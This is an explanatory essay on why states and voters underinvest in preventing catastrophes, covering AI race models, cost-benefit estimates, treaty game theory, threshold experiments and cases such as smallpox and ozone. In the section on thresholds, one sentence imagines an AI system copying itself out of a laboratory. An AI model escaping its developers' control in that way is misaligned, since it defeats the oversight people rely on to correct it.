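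The conclusion depends on assuming that if one state waits, the other will deploy. If *V* is 20, the leader can expect to lose 14 and the follower 20, but if neither deploys, neither loses anything. Each state would prefer to wait if it could trust the other to wait too, and the size of the catastrophe would then matter a great deal. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, published by the research organization RAND, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan answers that their model is about the choice before a race begins, and that once the race is under way, each side has to expect the other to accelerate. That may be true, but it is an assumption about what governments believe about each other, and inspections or a record of kept agreements could change those beliefs.

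Greater fear of a catastrophe can make a race worse if each side thinks its own system is the safer one, because it makes each more eager to get there first. In the same example, suppose a state believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Stopping the rival is then worth an extra 10 to the state, and the value of *V* at which it prefers to lead falls from 12.5 to zero.

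Tan's proposed remedies change what the two sides gain and lose. If the follower were guaranteed 40% of the winnings in this example, the threshold for racing would rise from 12.5 to the planner's 62.5. Alternatively, the leader could post a bond worth 2*D* and forfeit it if it deployed a system without a safety certificate. Tan accepts that nobody could afford such a bond against an existential catastrophe, though a smaller bond would still help. The model assumes there is already a regulator to collect the bond or a treaty to share the prize, but creating either would be the hard part between rival states.

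### Who is choosing?

So far the states have disagreed only about who should pay or who should win. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) raise a more basic objection. They criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach to existential risk, which combines the hope of improving on human nature through technology, the view that morality requires maximizing total well-being, and the view that effects on the distant future should often decide what people do now. They quote Ord's remark that if we steer humanity to a place of safety, we will have time to think, and ask who "we" is. Someone who hopes that technology will overcome human biological limits may see slower progress as a danger in itself, while someone else may see faster progress as the danger.

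Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and only then hold a long collective discussion about what kind of future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that this order doesn't work, because people must already have some idea of a good future to know which losses to guard against. They accept that extinction is a much easier case, since most people agree that it would be bad, but people who agree about that can still disagree about the remedies. They give the example of extreme, ubiquitous surveillance, which Bostrom discusses as a protection against existential threats. Some people would welcome such surveillance, while others would find it appalling.

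Cremer and Kemp also suspect that some writers treat a technology as unstoppable only when they want it. They argue that scholars of existential risk often support banning or delaying dangerous biological research but recommend research on safe AI instead of a delay. They suggest this may be partly because AI is central to the future these scholars hope for. This is a conjecture about motives, and Cremer and Kemp allow that people may simply think biological research is easier to stop. Their complaint about the lack of support for delaying AI dates from 2021, before prominent researchers and company heads began calling for slower development.

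Much of this criticism does not apply to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, because their planner need not care much about the distant future or want a galaxy full of people. The question of who "we" are does apply. Jones found that rich and poor people would want to take very different amounts of risk with AI, and averaging their preferences does not settle whose answer should count. Cremer and Kemp want such choices to be made through deliberative democratic processes. That would make the choice more legitimate, but it could produce either more or less safety than the planner would choose.

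In an April 2024 essay, the political scientist Daniel Drezner raises a different worry: politicians can win credit for responding to a crisis but hardly ever for preventing one, because voters rarely think about what would otherwise have happened. Drezner does not discuss growth models, but his point can be added to the calculation for separate states. A government that gets credit for only a twentieth of the benefit of its precautions has the same incentives as one of twenty free-riding states. A single world government could therefore behave like twenty separate ones if its voters gave too little thought to the disasters it prevented.

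Drezner also thinks that few interest groups care about existential risk, which leaves wealthy funders with unusual influence over the debate. There is some basis for this, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge support from the Future of Humanity Institute and from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Funding can affect which questions people study and which assumptions go unchallenged, but it doesn't make the equations wrong, and anyone can check them. Drezner concludes that other foundations should pay for better ideas, which seems right.

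### The case for simple models

A model that included every parliament, army and laboratory would be useless, because nobody could tell which part produced the result. A simple model can isolate one effect, which here is that richer people have more reason to pay for safety. This effect is a good reason to think a time of perils is possible, and the argument doesn't require many guesses about which technologies will arrive in which order.

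The direction of the effect also holds up well when Trammell and Aschenbrenner change the hazard function, but its size does not. In one variation, each unit of production has several independent safeguards, and a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. The hazard again rises and then falls. With the simulation's values for growth and utility, it eventually falls by 1% per year, compared with 0.4% in the original version. They also prove for a wide class of hazard functions that faster growth increases the planner's chance of survival whenever that chance is above zero, though for some functions in the class it is zero.

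But these tests all assume a planner. They show that the result holds under different assumptions about technology, but they don't vary who decides. The calculation for separate states does so only in a limited way, since it adds free-riding but not racing, and its key number, *n*, is a guess. A richer model of politics would need more such guesses, which is a fair argument for starting with the planner.

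An adviser could reasonably use the model to argue that a richer country can afford to spend a larger share of its income on safety. It would be much harder to use the model to argue against a particular pause in AI development, because the effect of a pause depends on what rivals do during it and whether anyone uses the time to improve safeguards. Predicting either requires evidence about how governments behave.

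## Why do governments underinvest in preventing catastrophe at home?

Governments often don't buy safety as soon as it is worth the cost, even when their own citizens would gain and no other country has to cooperate. The planner in a growth model does.

### Counting only people alive today

Governments have reason to spend more on preventing catastrophe even if they ignore people who will live centuries from now. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use for rules on road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Starting from Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war, they put the risk at 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade. That would give the average American about a 1% chance of dying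 in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Their $400 billion package includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring, stronger nuclear inspections and research on AI safety. They assume it would lower the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving about 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range. (Agencies base such figures on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death.) The total benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. About $517 billion of the discounted benefit goes to Americans alive today, which exceeds the package's cost even if benefits to everyone else are ignored.

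The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement, not a measurement. On the same assumptions, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. That is a thirtieth of the risk if Ord's estimate is right, but a third if the true risk is ten times lower. Shulman and Thornley offer a fallback argument about pandemics that avoids this problem. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and the world has had about one pandemic that bad per century. Spending up to $32 billion a year would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8%.

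In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) arrives at larger sums for AI alone. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending 5% of GDP every year. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even with no weight on future generations. In a University of Tasmania lecture published on the Australian Treasury's website, Andrew Leigh gives Jones's baseline figure as above 8% of GDP.

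One per cent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley's whole package costs about $40 billion. They priced a list of existing proposals, whereas Jones asks how much spending would be worthwhile if it worked reasonably well, and nobody knows how well it would work. Jones also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during Covid-19 to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The comparison is loose, because people also stayed at home voluntarily, but it suggests that large sacrifices are possible once a danger is visible.

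### Why the longtermist argument overshoots

Many longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's distant future goes well, argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent so many future lives. Shulman and Thornley, who are sympathetic, think democratic governments cannot use this argument to set policy. It would justify extreme sacrifices today for even a minuscule reduction in risk. A government that acted on it might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build sealed underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. It would lose the support of most of its citizens, so it could not sustain these policies.

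They add that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lower existential risk by almost as much, because the most effective measures pass the ordinary test and later ones tend to duplicate earlier ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance and early detection the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but adding the other removes only another quarter of a point. This is plausible, though some measures make others more effective. Early detection, for example, is worth more to a country that can make vaccines quickly. The claim that ordinary analysis would achieve almost as much therefore rests on a guess about which projects remain.

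Refuges for rebuilding civilization are an exception, since they would save few people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would fund them only as far as citizens want to pay for them. An average of $5 per American per year would raise $1.65 billion. Longtermists may try to persuade citizens to pay more, but they should not push governments to spend more than citizens want.

A policy that passes a cost-benefit test can still go unfunded. American presidents have required agencies to run these tests on major regulations since the 1980s, but much of this package is spending, which Congress has to approve. In 2022, two years after Covid-19 arrived, Congress dropped $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention when it turned the Build Back Better bill into the Inflation Reduction Act.

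### What voters reward

The best-known explanation is that prevention doesn't win votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether extra federal spending on disaster relief or preparedness helped the president's party at the polls. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood control. They used election results, disaster damage and spending records from more than 3,000 counties, covering the five American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. They compared each county with itself at different elections, after allowing for national swings.

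Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person increased the president's party's vote share in a county by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Federal spending also favored relief, at about $3.05 billion a year compared with $195 million for preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. Counties that received 1% more of it over two election cycles had about 0.105% less damage in the next. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle and preparedness spending $670 million over two cycles, so each dollar prevented

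(0.105 × $47 billion) / $670 million ≈ $7.37

of damage in a single cycle. Counting later cycles as well, with allowance for interest and for the wearing out of flood defences, brings the total to about $15. These figures look more precise than they are. The margin of error on the 0.105 allows anything from about $1.60 to $13 per cycle, and Healy and Malhotra note that the best project still waiting for money may do less good than the average one already built. Even the low end is a good return over four years.

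Some of Healy and Malhotra's results count against the view that voters simply don't care about the future. Voters gave no more credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the problem can't only be that benefits arrive after the president has left. They also rewarded relief only when it was paid directly to individuals, and not when it went to communities, for example to clear debris, so they may have been rewarding the payments themselves.

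Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that Healy and Malhotra measured votes and never asked people what they wanted. Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and ran a follow-up in 2023. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief. Most still wanted more prevention when it meant higher taxes, and many mentioned prevention before the interviewers did. Respondents also favoured hypothetical candidates who spent on prevention. Survey answers don't commit respondents to anything, but Gilens and colleagues also found that real ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

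Both sets of findings can be right. Voters decide directly on prevention in a ballot measure, and survey respondents are told what each candidate has done. In a presidential election, hardly anyone knows who paid for the local flood barrier, but people know when they receive a relief payment. Gilens and colleagues suggest this explanation, citing evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. That belief gives legislators little reason to publicize their prevention work.

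Short, one of the three, tells officials that they are wrong to assume voters won't reward prevention. That is a little overstated, because voters probably will reward it if they hear about it, but someone has to make sure they do. Floods are also easier to picture than an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster, so support for flood defences is only a rough guide to support for preventing something that has never happened.

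### Few lobbyists and short memories

Even a policy that most voters like needs someone to push for it. Shulman and Thornley observe that individuals free-ride much as countries do, because hardly anyone has a personal interest in working for a safer world, even though many would benefit from one. Leigh adds that firms have strong incentives to develop dangerous capabilities, because these are profitable, and weaker incentives to develop defences, because these also benefit their rivals. Legislators will therefore hear more from the people building a technology than from those worried about it.

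Turnover in government makes this worse, since each new administration has its own priorities. In 1995 the Federal Emergency Management Agency began paying for prevention in places without a recent disaster. Spending on preparedness reached $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election, then fell to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election as the Bush administration shifted its focus to terrorism. (The later figure is $3.55 if one counts new grants to fire departments, most of them aimed at terrorism.) Relief spending doubled to $68 per person over the same period.

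In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) report similar complaints from interviews with 16 officials and advisers who worked on AI or biotechnology. One adviser said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because politicians treat each emergency as a freak event. Another compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs" who have no time to think beyond the next problem. Anyone asking a finance ministry for preparedness money has to say what return it will bring, but preparedness has no standard definition.

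Nathan and Hyams interviewed only 16 people, recruited through their contacts, so their study can't establish how common these problems are. But the interviews show that weak political interest in a subject can sometimes help. One interviewee said they had persuaded a congressional aide to change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to ethics research. The member of Congress reportedly didn't much care about the issue. Someone would probably have objected if the subject had been more contested.

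### Does fear of extinction make people less patient?

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, propose a cause that would operate even with perfect politicians. People discount the future partly because they might not be there to enjoy it. Let *m* be the yearly chance that one person dies of ordinary causes, and *M* the yearly chance of human extinction. A selfish person values next year's well-being at (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*) times this year's. For someone who cares equally about their descendants, births make up for deaths. If the birth rate is *b*, the factor becomes

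(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b),

which is simply 1 − *M* when the population is constant. Having children protects a family against the death of any one member, but nothing protects it against extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe in a higher risk of extinction will become less patient and invest less in preventing it, which raises the risk further.

The first half of this argument is sound. The second depends on what a prevention project does, but Growiec and Prettner's model takes *M* as fixed and so contains no such project. Suppose people discount the future at 2% a year for reasons other than extinction risk, and the yearly risk of extinction rises from 0.1% to 1%. The value of the whole future falls from about 48 years of present well-being to about 33. A project that lowers this year's risk by 0.01 percentage points was worth 1.7 days of present well-being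 before the rise and is worth 1.2 days after it, as the paradox predicts. But the value of a project that removes a tenth of this year's risk rises from 1.7 days to 12, because there is ten times as much risk to remove. Greater danger therefore weakens the case for building schools and for small fixed improvements in safety, but strengthens the case for projects that remove a given share of the risk.

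Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe that a measure will work, which covers much of what safety policy is meant to do. They also say that governments currently behave as if the risk of extinction were about zero. If so, fear of extinction can't be holding down spending now, though it might later if people come to think that catastrophe is both likely and unavoidable.

### Giving future generations an office

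Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* divides the causes of political short-termism into ignorance, lack of motivation, and institutions that hinder well-meaning officials. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, favours giving future people representatives, such as commissioners or parliamentary committees. It counts new bodies in Finland, Singapore and the United Kingdom as successes but is unsure how much such reforms change policy, which is harder to observe than the creation of an office.

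Hungary's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2007, who could investigate complaints and take part in court cases. In 2012 it merged the post into the general ombudsman's office, with fewer powers. Israel's parliament also had a commissioner, who could ask for time to examine bills, but it let the post lapse after one term. The Welsh commissioner's office, created by a 2015 law, has lasted longer. The commissioner can advise public bodies and make them explain themselves, but can't stop them. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway that the commissioner had opposed. The first minister cited the cost and the environmental damage, so it is hard to know how much the commissioner's opposition mattered. These cases fit the suspicion that politicians tolerate such offices as long as they are weak, though three cases are too few to establish a rule.

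Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. The committee leads parliament's response to a report on the future that the government submits once per term, but it rarely handles bills. The large stockpiles of medical supplies that Finland had when the Covid-19 pandemic began came from a separate supply agency, and probably owe more to the country's experience of war than to the committee.

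Tyler John and William MacAskill's *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021) goes further, proposing government research bodies on the long term, compulsory assessments of how policies affect posterity, citizens' assemblies on the future, and a legislative chamber to represent future generations. No national government has tried such a chamber. It would have the power that the commissioners lack, but current legislators would have to give up some of their own. If Gilens and colleagues are right about voters, a more modest reform may be more promising. An independent body could publish what each government has spent on prevention and what damage it has avoided, so that politicians can take the credit.

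The UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. It is not binding, and it only takes note of the Secretary-General's proposal for a special envoy. The Assembly will not formally review progress until the session that opens in September 2028, so in 2026 there is little evidence by which to judge the declaration.

### Are democracies more short-sighted than autocracies?

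Being able to plan decades ahead does not guarantee good judgement, although elections every few years do seem to cause short-termism, and an autocrat who expects to rule for decades has some reason to plan ahead. China kept its one-child policy for about 35 years, which few elected governments could have done, but the policy left the country with a rapidly ageing population. Autocrats can also hide their mistakes, as Soviet leaders did after the anthrax release of 1979.

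Cross-country comparisons provide some evidence that democracies plan better for the long term. *The Good Ancestor* (Krznaric, 2020) uses an index of how well countries provide for future generations, on which democracies mostly score high and autocracies mostly score low. But rich countries are more often democratic, so wealth could explain part of the difference. Elected politicians can impose early costs for later benefits, as Canada's governments did in the late 1990s when they raised pension contributions to cover costs that were decades away.

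The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine, while China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed tens of millions. But Sen and Jean Drèze also calculated that democratic India's higher ordinary death rate killed more people every eight years or so than China's famine did. Indian voters and newspapers would not have forgiven a famine, but they tolerated slow losses that never became a single event. This suggests that democracies guard well against disasters that voters can picture and blame on someone, but most existential risks don't fit that description before they happen.

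*Cooperating with the Future* (Hauser et al., 2014) suggests that majority rule itself isn't the problem. In the experiment, groups of five people drew on a shared pool, one group after another. If a group took no more than half, the pool refilled for the next group; if it took more, later groups got nothing. When each person decided alone, the pool almost always ran out, mainly because a minority took far too much. When the group voted and everyone received the median amount, the pool consistently lasted. Voting let the majority restrain the greedy and assured people willing to hold back that others would have to do so too.

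Unlike governments dealing with AI or engineered pathogens, the players knew exactly how much they could safely take, and they faced no lobbyists. Still, most were willing to leave something for strangers who could never repay them. Voting stopped working when it bound only some members of the group, much as a national election binds only one country.

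## When do countries free-ride on each other's safety efforts?

A government that has won over its own voters still has to decide how much to spend on precautions that mostly benefit other countries. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that free-riding is worse in larger groups, because each member's share of the benefit is smaller and the others are less likely to notice or respond if one member stops contributing. He thought large groups succeed mainly when they can offer benefits only to contributors, such as insurance that only union members can buy. He also expected the biggest members to contribute more than their share, because they have the most to gain.

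### A treaty that enforces itself

Under anarchy a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning each party prefers to keep it. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Scott Barrett (1998) turned Olson's argument into a model. Each country either restrains itself or doesn't. If *z* countries do, each of them gets −*c* + *dz* and each of the others gets *bz*, where *c* is what a country gives up by restraining itself, *d* is what a restrained country gains from each act of restraint, including its own, and *b* is what an unrestrained country gains from each.

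Suppose there are 100 countries, and each gives up 3.5 by exercising restraint, while each act of restraint gives 1 to every country, including the one that acts. A country that acts alone has a net loss of 2.5, but if all 100 act, each has a net gain of 96.5.

Now suppose some countries sign a treaty and do whatever is best for the members as a group. Three members would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 from contributing, so they wouldn't contribute. Four members would get 0.5 each. If one of the four left, the other three would stop contributing and the country that left would get 0 instead of 0.5, so it stays. But a fifth member would get 1.5 inside the treaty and 4 outside it, because the other four would still contribute. The same reasoning rules out every larger treaty. The only stable treaty has four members, who get 0.5 each, while the 96 outsiders get 4 each without contributing.

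The other 99 members of a universal treaty could try to deter a country from leaving by threatening to abandon restraint. But carrying out the threat would lower each one's payoff by 95.5, so the country can expect them not to follow through. In standard game theory, patient players who interact repeatedly can sustain cooperation in a group of any size. Barrett adds the condition that the punishers must not be tempted to call off the punishment. Under that condition, only small groups can cooperate fully, as Olson concluded.

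How small depends on the cost of restraint:

| Cost of restraint | Members of the stable treaty | Gain per member | Gain per country if all took part | Share of the possible world gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 4% |
| 50.5 | 51 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 51% |
| 99.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |

In the last row, every country joins, but they gain very little by cooperating. Barrett concludes that states can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small, which is a good reason not to judge a treaty by how many countries sign it.

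The model assumes that countries are identical and that restraint is all or nothing. It is still more favorable to cooperation than the earlier calculation with twenty states, which allowed no treaties. Its result is less discouraging for dangers that only a few states can create. If only four of the hundred countries had anything dangerous to restrain, a four-country treaty would cover the whole danger. The number of states with large nuclear arsenals or leading AI companies is not much higher, though distrust between military rivals is a separate obstacle.

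### How efforts combine

In Barrett's example, each country's restraint adds to everyone else's. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that contributions to a public good can also combine in other ways, and the right kind of treaty depends on how they combine.

Limiting warming from greenhouse gases depends on countries' total effort. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, so each country can leave the cutting to others. A treaty can start without every country, but it has to penalize those that stay out or reward those that join.

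Disease eradication depends on the weakest link, because a virus that survives in one country can return to all the others. A country that does too little also loses the benefit, so the usual obstacle is that some governments can't afford the work or have more urgent problems. A treaty for this kind of problem needs to include every country, set a minimum standard, provide inspections to reassure countries that have met it, and fund those that can't. Because every country is needed, the last one to comply can demand a lot in return.

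Laboratory safety only partly belongs in the same category, although people often put it there. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 1% chance per year of releasing a dangerous pathogen. Making any one of them perfectly safe lowers the total risk from 9.6% to 8.6%, so safety is a total-effort problem in this case. If one of the ten instead has a 20% chance, the total risk is about 27%. Bringing that laboratory up to the standard of the others lowers the total to 9.6%, while making one of the others perfectly safe hardly helps. Inspectors and money should therefore go to the worst laboratories first.

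Asteroid deflection depends on the best single effort, since one successful mission protects everyone. A country with 5% of the world's population still has reason to pay for any project whose benefit to the world is more than twenty times its cost. NASA needed no treaty for its DART mission, which changed the orbit of a small asteroid in 2022 for about $325 million. Governments might still want a treaty to settle who decides when and how to deflect an asteroid. A deflection that only partly works could move the point of impact from one country to another, and a country that can push an asteroid away from Earth might also be able to push one towards it.

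### Experiments on shared catastrophe

Many dangers also have a threshold beyond which gradual harm becomes a disaster. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, tested whether the fear of a shared disaster makes people cooperate. They put students in groups of six, gave each student €40, and let them pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If a group's account held less than €120 (an average of €20 per player) at the end, everyone in the group risked losing whatever they had kept. Five of ten groups reached the target when the chance of loss was 90%, one of ten did when it was 50%, and none did when it was 10%.

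The failures at a 10% risk of loss are easy to understand, because a player who paid nothing could expect to keep €36, compared with €20 after paying a fair share. At a 90% risk, a player who paid nothing could expect to keep only €4 if the group failed, yet half the groups still failed, most of them narrowly.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students into groups of ten. Each player announced a target for the group and a pledge before buying chips for the common effort. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

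When players knew both the threshold and the size of the loss, eight of ten groups bought enough chips to avoid the loss. In each of the two groups that failed, a single player had broken a pledge. All ten groups succeeded when the loss was uncertain, ranging from €10 to €20. But when the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, no group bought enough to be safe. The average group purchase fell from 151 chips to 77, although players proposed an average target of 166. With a known threshold, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but with an uncertain one, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged.

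The reason is that one more chip can be worth much more to a player when the threshold is known. If the threshold is 150 and a player's group would otherwise have 149 chips, the player saves €15 by buying one for €1. Each player wants to contribute as long as the others do, so the free-riding problem becomes a coordination problem. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* describes this as nature itself enforcing the agreement. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, a chip within that range lowers the risk by only one percentage point. It is worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the player who buys it for €1.

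Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down, with 500 students and five degrees of uncertainty. They predicted success if the range was narrower than

*X*/(c<sub>B</sub> − *b*) = 15/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips,

where *X* is the loss, c<sub>B</sub> the price of an expensive chip and *b* what a chip pays back to its buyer.

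| Where the threshold could be | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip within the range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | €15.05 for the chip that reaches it | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 condition had at least a 30% chance of escaping. The break occurs where the formula predicts, which is impressive for such a simple theory.

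In reality people would start out uncertain about the threshold and might learn more later. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave 240 people in groups of six a version of Milinski's game in which missing the threshold cost them 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, and others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Nine of the ten groups with a known threshold paid in at least $120, compared with three of the ten that knew only the range. Four of ten did so when a mid-game warning narrowed the range to $84–$156, and seven of ten when it narrowed the range to $108–$132. With so few groups, the difference between three and seven could be chance, although average payments rose clearly after the more precise warning. Only two of the ten groups that received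 the more precise warning paid in $132, the amount certain to meet the threshold.

### Do existential risks have known thresholds?

Countries are more likely to free-ride when they don't know where the threshold for catastrophe lies, and most of these risks have no clear threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets become unstable somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a range far too wide to make countries coordinate in their experiment. Research on dangerous pathogens has no safe number of experiments, because each one adds a small chance of an accident. For AI, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes harms as lacking clear boundaries and thresholds as largely arbitrary. For example, if a system copied itself out of a laboratory but couldn't improve itself further, it would be unclear whether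 anyone had crossed a threshold.

Mengesha argues from the threshold experiments that cooperation collapses when either the location of a threshold or the consequences of crossing it are uncertain. The claim about consequences is wrong for the 2012 experiment, in which groups did well without knowing how large the loss would be, although they knew it would be at least €10. People often disagree about whether AI will cause any catastrophe at all. That is more like Milinski's game with a 10% or 50% chance of loss, in which most groups failed.

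More encouragingly, the range of uncertainty that players can tolerate grows in proportion to the loss. If each player had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, cooperation could have been an equilibrium under Barrett and Dannenberg's formula even if the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Human extinction is an enormous loss for any country, so a government that took the danger fully into account might have reason to do its part despite great uncertainty. But doing nothing would still be an equilibrium, and a government that treats the probability of extinction as close to zero also treats the expected loss as small.

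Governments can set a limit themselves, such as a cap on warming or on computing power. But exceeding it doesn't automatically cause a disaster, so a treaty has to penalize countries that exceed it.

### Cooperation without a central enforcer

Players facing an uncertain threshold still bought about 77 chips, although self-interested players would be expected to buy none. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found similar behaviour outside the laboratory. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had looked after shared pastures, irrigation canals and fishing grounds for generations without selling them or handing them to the state. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers listed the good fishing spots, drew lots for them each September and then moved one spot along every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. Cheating was easy to detect because the fisher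 assigned to a spot that day would arrive and object.

Ostrom found that arrangements for sharing a resource tend to last when it is clear who may use it, the users help make the rules and watch one another, and penalties start small. Barrett objects that governments were never entirely absent. National legislation had already given the Alanya cooperative authority over how the resource was shared, and the state could have stepped in. Countries have no such authority above them. They also can't exclude a free-rider from the benefits of a safer world, as villagers can exclude a stranger from a pasture. Starting with small penalties is also little use if the first violation might be fatal.

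The lesson applies best to small groups of states. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that regional problems are easier to solve than global ones because fewer countries are involved and neighbours deal with each other more often. Ostrom later recommended a polycentric approach to climate change, in which cities, regions and nations act without waiting for a global treaty. *Economic experiments support Ostrom’s polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* reports favourable results from student volunteers playing Milinski's game, but in a laboratory, where the experimenter enforces the rules.

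### Smallpox

Smallpox eradication is the clearest success in solving a weakest-link problem. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign in 1967, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million. Countries that still had smallpox paid about two thirds of this, and foreign donors paid the rest. The United States had no smallpox of its own but was spending roughly $150 million a year to keep it out, so it stood to save money by helping poorer countries eradicate the disease. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine despite the Cold War.

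Smallpox eradication succeeded, as the theory predicts when everyone wants the result and richer countries can help those that struggle. WHO was still short of money for much of the campaign, because donors could free-ride on one another. Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate because it had no animal hosts, its victims were easy to recognize, and the vaccine was cheap and survived heat. The campaign against polio, which began in 1988, missed its target date of 2000 partly because the virus kept spreading in a few countries.

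Eradication also created a new weakest link. In 1978, after the last natural case, smallpox from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed a medical photographer. Countries then stopped routine vaccination, which made any remaining stock of the virus, including the Soviet Union's weaponized smallpox, more dangerous.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Nearly every country joined and phased out the worst chemicals, even though protecting the ozone layer is a total-effort problem involving almost 200 countries. For such a problem, Barrett's basic model predicts a treaty that either has few members or requires little of them.

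Barrett's explanation is that the treaty restricted trade in these chemicals between members and non-members. If an outsider in the 100-country example loses 0.1 for every member that stops trading with it, then with *z* members, another country gets *z* − 2.5 by joining and 0.9*z* by staying out. Once *z* is above 25, every remaining country does better by joining. A country that left a universal treaty would see its payoff fall from 96.5 to 89.1. If members lose as much as outsiders do from each broken trade link, the tipping point rises to 62. Countries therefore need some assurance that enough others will join. The Montreal Protocol provided it by taking effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption.

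Rich countries also paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. Barrett doubts that such payments solve free-riding by themselves, because someone still has to get the rich countries to pay. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases copied several features of the ozone treaty but had no comparable penalty for staying out, and the United States never ratified it.

The effect of the ozone treaty's trade measures is hard to isolate. A few companies made most of the CFCs, substitutes were on the way, and the US government calculated that cutting CFCs would be worthwhile for Americans even if no other country cut them. The trade measures probably mattered most for countries with less to gain from cutting CFCs. They also depended on members controlling something outsiders wanted to buy, which may be true of advanced computer chips but not of most laboratory work on pathogens.

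### The Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but no country is bound by it yet. Governments had put off the hardest question, which was how to share pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Countries are supposed to share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens quickly. In return, according to Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026), participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produce them in a pandemic. WHO would distribute these according to risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

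Early warning of an outbreak helps everyone, but scarce vaccines are not a public good, because a dose that goes to one country can't go to another. Countries with outbreaks control the virus samples and countries with drug companies control the vaccines, so each side can withhold something until the other commits to sharing. In 2007, for example, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it expected foreign companies to use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford.

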